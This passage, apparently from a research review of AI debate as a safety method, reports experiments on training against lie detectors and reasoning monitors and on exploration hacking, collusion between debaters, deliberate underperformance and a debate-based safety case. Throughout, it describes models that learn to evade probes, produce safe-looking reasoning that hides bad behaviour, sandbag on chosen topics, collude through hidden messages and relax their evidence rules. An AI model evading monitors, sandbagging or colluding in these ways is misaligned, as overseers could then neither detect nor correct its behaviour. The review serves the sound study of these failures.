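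Larger penalties are only a partial solution. In Wong and colleagues' runs, they suppressed cheating more often but also encouraged the model to focus on lowering the monitor's score. Under the heaviest penalties, which were proportional to that score, 40% of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers. Discarding flagged answers instead of penalising them prevented the model's activations from shifting in ways that weakened the probe, but the model still learned to cheat by exploiting errors the probe had made from the start.

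Wong and colleagues then combined several improvements, including easier problems and a lower alarm threshold, and tested them on two other tasks. On medical questions, either kind of monitor reduced agreement with patients' mistaken suggestions by more than 22 percentage points, to about the level seen when training didn't reward it. On short biographies, where inventing facts increased the model's reward, a better model judge reduced invented facts by 86 points and the probe by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of invented facts in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

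Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, also used probes against false statements. Their probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so training could change the text but not the activations used to score it. The full system reduced false claims by 58%, mostly by flagging and correcting them as the model wrote. The trained model on its own made 10% fewer false claims. Prasad and colleagues found that the model learned to correct itself more easily than to evade the probes, though they warn that longer training could change this.

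### Whether the detector still works afterwards

Training against a detector can also spoil it as an independent check on the finished model, so some safety researchers want developers to use detectors only for audits. Nanda argues for more research before ruling out their use in training, partly because the tools available for audits are weak too. "We don't have lie detectors that I trust," Nanda writes. Commenters on the essay reply that if a model stops setting off a detector it was trained against, nobody can tell whether the bad behaviour has gone or only the signal the detector picked up.

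Fel and colleagues tested how much of the signal remained. When they let the training algorithm adjust the model's activations directly to lower the score, the original detector's accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, close to chance. When the score affected only the reward, accuracy stayed between 87% and 90%. In both cases, a new detector fitted to the trained model was 97% to 98% accurate. But fitting a new detector requires new labelled examples, and a developer who doesn't know that the old one has failed may not collect them.

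A second detector offers only limited protection. Wong and colleagues trained a model against one model judge, whose accuracy fell by 43%. On the same answers, the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. However, Cundy and Gleave found that many lies that escaped their detector still scored higher than truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught some of these lies but also flagged more truthful answers.

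### Monitors of written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can monitor it for signs of deception. OpenAI showed in 2025 that penalising suspicious reasoning can lead a model to write reasoning that hides bad behaviour from the monitor. It therefore proposed rewarding or penalising only the final output.

Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, found that even training only on outputs can make a model's reasoning less revealing. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to produce safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. Drori and colleagues propose two changes to training that reduce the problem.

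In debate, too, hiding the debaters' reasoning from the judge, as Kenton and colleagues did, doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will remain useful to a developer who wants to audit it.

### What competition might change

All the lie-detector and monitor experiments described above trained one model at a time. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) uses internal signals to train several agents, but they are all parts of one document-retrieval system. No published experiment appears to have used a lie detector while training models to compete before a judge.

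Detecting deception may still be possible in a contest. *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites earlier work that detected deception from models' activations in *Among Us*, a game in which impostors lie to the other players. But a debater assigned to defend a false answer is also playing a role, and the anti-factual personas in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* exposed failures in existing probes. A detector that flags everything the debater on the false side says would reveal which answer is false without teaching either debater to argue honestly.

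Competition could also strengthen the incentive to evade. If an undetected lie gains a debater *g* and a detected one costs it *c*, both compared with arguing honestly, random lying stops paying only when the detection rate exceeds

*g* / (*g* + *c*)

In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the required detection rate is 1/(1 + 2), or one third. The critic in the earlier invented example wins 40% of the time with an honest critique of a correct answer and 75% with a misleading one. If it forfeits the debate when caught, the required rate is 0.35/0.75, or 47%. If an honest critique would win only 10% of the time, the rate rises to 87%, because a critic that expects to lose anyway has little to lose by lying. An extra penalty equal to the value of a win would lower the 87% to 37%.

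The safest training method, which uses a fixed set of examples, is harder to use in a debate. Each debater has to respond to an opponent that keeps changing, so old debates soon go out of date. Generating new ones lets both debaters explore, which made evasion more common in Cundy and Gleave's experiment.

On the other hand, an opposing critic that knew which sentence had set off the detector could show the judge what was wrong with it. The judge could then check a specific claim instead of having to trust the detector. But a critic might also cite false alarms to discredit true statements, so the judge would need to treat an alarm only as a reason to investigate, as Cundy and Gleave's careful reviewers do.

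Sharing the lie detector's alarms with the critic is riskier when the same model is also the proposer, as in Kenton and colleagues' training. What the model learns about the detector while acting as the critic could help it avoid alarms when it acts as the proposer. Developers could use separate models or show the alarms only to the judge.

Even an excellent detector would miss falsehoods that the debater doesn't recognise as false, including some that Wei and colleagues' prosecutors invented. In an obfuscated argument, the debater's activations may look the same for the false step as for a true one. A detector might still pick up that the debater doubts its overall conclusion, so a reviewer would at least know that the argument needs a closer look.

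## Opponents that hold back, and the safety case for debate

A lie detector can flag a falsehood that nobody has mentioned, but debate relies on the critic to point it out. If the critic finds a flaw and keeps quiet, the judge may take the silence as a sign that the answer is sound. Most of the experiments described so far assume that the critic tries to win, which is reasonable because training rewards winning. But a capable model might deliberately avoid trying the behaviours that training would reinforce, a strategy researchers call exploration hacking. Two copies of a model might also collude by not exposing each other's lies.

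### Objections that a critic never raises

Reinforcement learning can make a behaviour more common only if the model sometimes tries it. Suppose a critic has detected a fatal flaw in an answer but has an incentive to hide it, and the training algorithm samples eight of its critiques. If the critic mentions the flaw in 1% of its critiques, at least one of the eight will mention it about 8% of the time, and over thousands of debates such critiques will become common. But if the critic mentions it once in a million critiques, the algorithm will almost never have such a critique to reinforce.

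A developer would struggle to tell this critic from one that can't find the flaw, because the reward levels off in both cases. Kenton and colleagues found that their proposers and critics stopped improving against each other well before training ended. Nothing suggests that those models were holding back, but the same plateau would appear if they were.

Outside debate, *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that models built to underperform on chosen tasks can resist reinforcement learning. However, monitors could detect these models, and training them on examples of good answers quickly restored their performance.

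### How a zero-sum reward discourages collusion

Suppose the judge accepts a flawed answer 80% of the time when the critic stays silent and 30% of the time when the critic exposes the flaw. Under a zero-sum reward, the critic's expected reward is 0.2 if it stays silent and 0.7 if it exposes the flaw. A critic that breaks an agreement to stay silent therefore gains 0.5, and training will reinforce that behavior.

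*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that without zero-sum rewards, debaters have an incentive to collaborate, possibly at the expense of accuracy. *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* adds that rule changes that look helpful could create this problem. For example, a developer who wants clear verdicts might take a point from both debaters whenever the judge can't decide. A critic who raises a subtle flaw might win 30% of the time, lose 10% and leave the judge undecided 60%. If the debaters split a one-point reward evenly when the judge is undecided, raising the flaw earns 0.6 points on average and conceding earns nothing. With the new penalty, raising the flaw earns 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, so the critic does better to concede.

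*PROVE* (2026) describes a similar failure among model agents that check each other's work for a reward that isn't zero-sum. An agent with no evidence earns more by accepting another agent's work whenever that work is right more than half the time. The agents learned this from feedback during the game, without any change to their weights. Of 100 agents, 98 wrote a private note relaxing the rule about evidence before they first broke it. Penalising harmful mistakes is a poor remedy because the penalty would have to grow without limit as the agents' work became more reliable.

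Agreement alone doesn't prove collusion, since the rules that Irving and colleagues proposed let both debaters defend the same true answer.

### When the debaters are copies of one model

When one model plays both roles, its two rewards always add up to 1, so whatever it gains as the critic it loses as the proposer. If it had the same goal in both roles, such as keeping a vulnerability in a company's code hidden, staying silent as the critic wouldn't lower its total reward. But the training algorithm reinforces whatever earns more reward in each role separately, so a critic that occasionally reveals the vulnerability will learn to reveal it more often.

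Brown, Kirch and colleagues write in two linked 2026 posts on exploration hacking in debate that copies of a model are likely to share goals and may find it easier to coordinate, either through hidden messages or because each can predict what the other will do. But a zero-sum setup rewards the opponent for every slip, so Brown and colleagues expect collusion between copies to depend heavily on whether they ever slip. The incentive to collude would also be weaker if the models took their goals from their prompts, which differ between the two roles.

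*Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) suggests, based on a simulated market, that training may preserve collusion more easily than it creates it. Gradient training alone, the usual way of updating a model's weights, never led the sellers to collude, even though all of them could profit from keeping prices high. Sellers that started out colluding continued in all five runs if they almost always chose their preferred action, and stopped in all five if they varied their choices. If debate is similar, collusion that a model learns before debate training is a greater worry than collusion that arises during it. Debaters have less to gain from colluding than sellers do, because their reward is zero-sum.

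### Debaters that underperform on one topic

Brown and colleagues tested whether training removes deliberate underperformance. They used debaters that did badly on health questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and measured how quickly the debaters improved.

In one experiment, only the critic, a model with eight billion parameters, was trained. It had to agree or disagree with a fixed proposer that lied on half the questions. At the start of training, the critic caught 8% of the lies about health, even though it could answer the questions correctly when asked directly. The unaltered model caught 56%.

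The judge was usually a program that had the correct answers but sometimes did not penalise the critic for accepting a lie about health. If it penalised a share *c* of accepted lies, the critic earned 1 − *c* on average for accepting a lie and 1 for exposing it. With *c* at 10%, exposing a lie therefore still earned more, but only by 0.1.

The weaker the judge, the further the critic lagged behind an unaltered model that received the same training. Even with a perfect judge, the critic lost the habit slowly. After 6,380 training steps, it caught 74% of the lies about health and was still improving, whereas the unaltered model had levelled off near 90% much earlier. Language-model judges did slightly worse than programs with the same catch rate, perhaps because a model repeats its mistakes on the same questions, though Brown and colleagues did not test that explanation. They also don't yet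 know whether weak judges slow the recovery because the penalty is smaller or because it is less predictable.

The other experiment was closer to ordinary debate training. A 30-billion-parameter model played both proposer and critic for a zero-sum reward, and either an answer key or a language model decided the winner. The model started out giving wrong answers on every subject. Both debaters then received prompts to keep underperforming on health questions and answer everything else normally.

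Accuracy on other subjects recovered towards the original model's level, but accuracy on health recovered much more slowly, especially when debates had more rounds. The debaters agreed with each other less often on health questions than on others, so collusion does not explain the difference. They also often gave away that they were underperforming, and the judge penalised them for it.

Brown and colleagues concluded that improvement on other subjects had stopped carrying over to health, a failure they call generalisation splitting. They tested this by changing the share of health questions in training:

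| Health questions in training | Debaters told to underperform on health | Debaters not told to underperform |
|---|---|---|
| None | Health barely improves | Health recovers almost as well as other subjects |
| About 14% (the usual mix) | Health recovers much more slowly than other subjects | Both recover quickly |
| Half | Both recover at the same, fairly slow rate | Both recover quickly |

Training reduced the underperformance in both experiments but had not eliminated it by the end of the ordinary runs. How often the topic comes up evidently matters a great deal. Each self-play run included about 33,000 debates, of which some 4,600 were about health. A topic that made up one question in a thousand would have come up only about 33 times. Frequency may also explain why the reward so easily overrode the prompts to mislead in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, where those prompts applied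 to every problem.

No humans judged these debates, but a human judge who misses most lies on a specialised subject would presumably correct a critic as slowly as the weaker programs did. The experiments don't show that a model would start holding back on its own, because Brown and colleagues induced the behaviour. The models were also small, and the multiple-choice questions were much simpler than the tasks developers would need debate for.

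### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The danger they examine most closely is sabotage, such as reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The safety case makes four main claims:

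1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest, which here means that it gives correct answers.
3. The agent will not become much less honest while the company is using it.
4. The setting can tolerate the mistakes that remain.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

To show that the agent is good at the game, a developer needs evidence that training has come close to an equilibrium. A plateau in reward can't show this, so Buhl and colleagues ask for an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't giving up much reward by leaving strategies untried. Nobody yet knows how to provide such a guarantee.

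Theory offers limited help. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved that players can efficiently approach certain weak kinds of equilibrium even when their possible moves include every sentence of a given length. The proof assumes each player can use a procedure that finds the best response to its opponent's past play. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a model will find this response, and an exploration-hacking model deliberately avoids it. In practice, Guan and Hou's small models learned almost nothing from prover–estimator debate, the protocol Buhl and colleagues had in mind.

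The claim about honesty requires a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as an exhaustive process in which judges consider every argument and counterargument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since published a theorem for prover–estimator debate that partly meets this requirement, but it protects honest arguments only if they are stable. The developer must also show that the exhaustive process would reach the truth. It might not if people make systematic errors, or if a correct answer depends on research experience that nobody can spell out step by step. In the sketch, a model imitates the human judges, so the developer would also need evidence that this model isn't misrepresenting their judgement, perhaps in collusion with the debaters.

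Even a debater that always supports the correct verdict may have other aims. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse the version of debate in which a debater predicts human judgements and the judge tolerates small errors. If *K*, the measure of sensitivity introduced earlier, equals 1, the tolerance is about 1 in 600. A debater can shift many predictions slightly in one direction to convey information unrelated to the question, and still win. Copies of a model could presumably coordinate this way. Holland and colleagues propose checking for errors that persist over many rounds, which would reduce how much information a debater could convey but not eliminate it. They have not tested this on language models.

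Continued training supports the claim that the agent will stay honest. The company would run debates on the agent's answers and actions throughout deployment and regularly retrain the model with the same reward as before. It would need to show that the updates come often enough to correct any drift and reach every copy of the model. No published experiment appears to have tested this with debate. Retraining also comes too late if a single mistake could be catastrophic. For such settings, Buhl and colleagues suggest debating possible actions before the agent takes one, but they are far from confident that this would work.

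To support the claim about tolerance, the company has to estimate how many bad actions successful sabotage would require and show that the agent is very unlikely to take that many in one session. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per session, one in a thousand is bad on average, and sabotage requires ten bad actions. If errors are independent, about one session in nine million will have ten or more. But an agent that behaves perfectly in nine sessions and takes ten bad actions in the tenth has the same average error rate, so the company also needs evidence that errors don't cluster. Resetting the data centre makes it harder to spread a plan over several sessions, though Buhl and colleagues warn that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

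*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in safety-critical industries, where engineers use a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to a justification written after development, because the sketch specifies how to train and monitor the agent. The sketch is weaker on evidence, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), where Buhl and colleagues wrote it, lists testing debate and similar methods as an open research problem.

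### Checking whether an opponent is holding back

The only countermeasure that Brown and colleagues showed to work in their self-play experiment was to include many more health questions. They don't consider it realistic, because a developer wouldn't normally know which topic a model was underperforming on.

Buhl and colleagues suggest a test that doesn't require knowing the topic. After training, the developer freezes the proposer and continues to train its opponent. If the proposer's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that the proposer was not exploration hacking. But the test can mislead, because the opponent might lower the proposer's reward by bluffing the judge, or leave it unchanged by continuing to hide the same objections. Kenton and colleagues and Brown and colleagues have trained critics against fixed proposers, but for other purposes and mainly with rewards based on known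 answers.

Another proposal is to sample many critiques from a model the developer already trusts and compare the best one (best-of-N) with the trained critic's usual output. If the trusted model's best critique scores much higher, the trained critic has probably left good objections untried. This test can't reveal objections beyond the trusted model's ability, and nobody appears to have tried it on debaters.

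Training the critic as a separate model could reduce the shared goals and knowledge that make collusion easier, but Brown and colleagues caution that even models with different architectures might infer that they have similar goals. Untrained critics failed in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, which suggests that the critic would also have to keep learning. Guan and Hou updated their two players separately, but the models learned too little to provide evidence about collusion. No published experiment appears to have compared shared and separate weights in debaters with a reason to collude.
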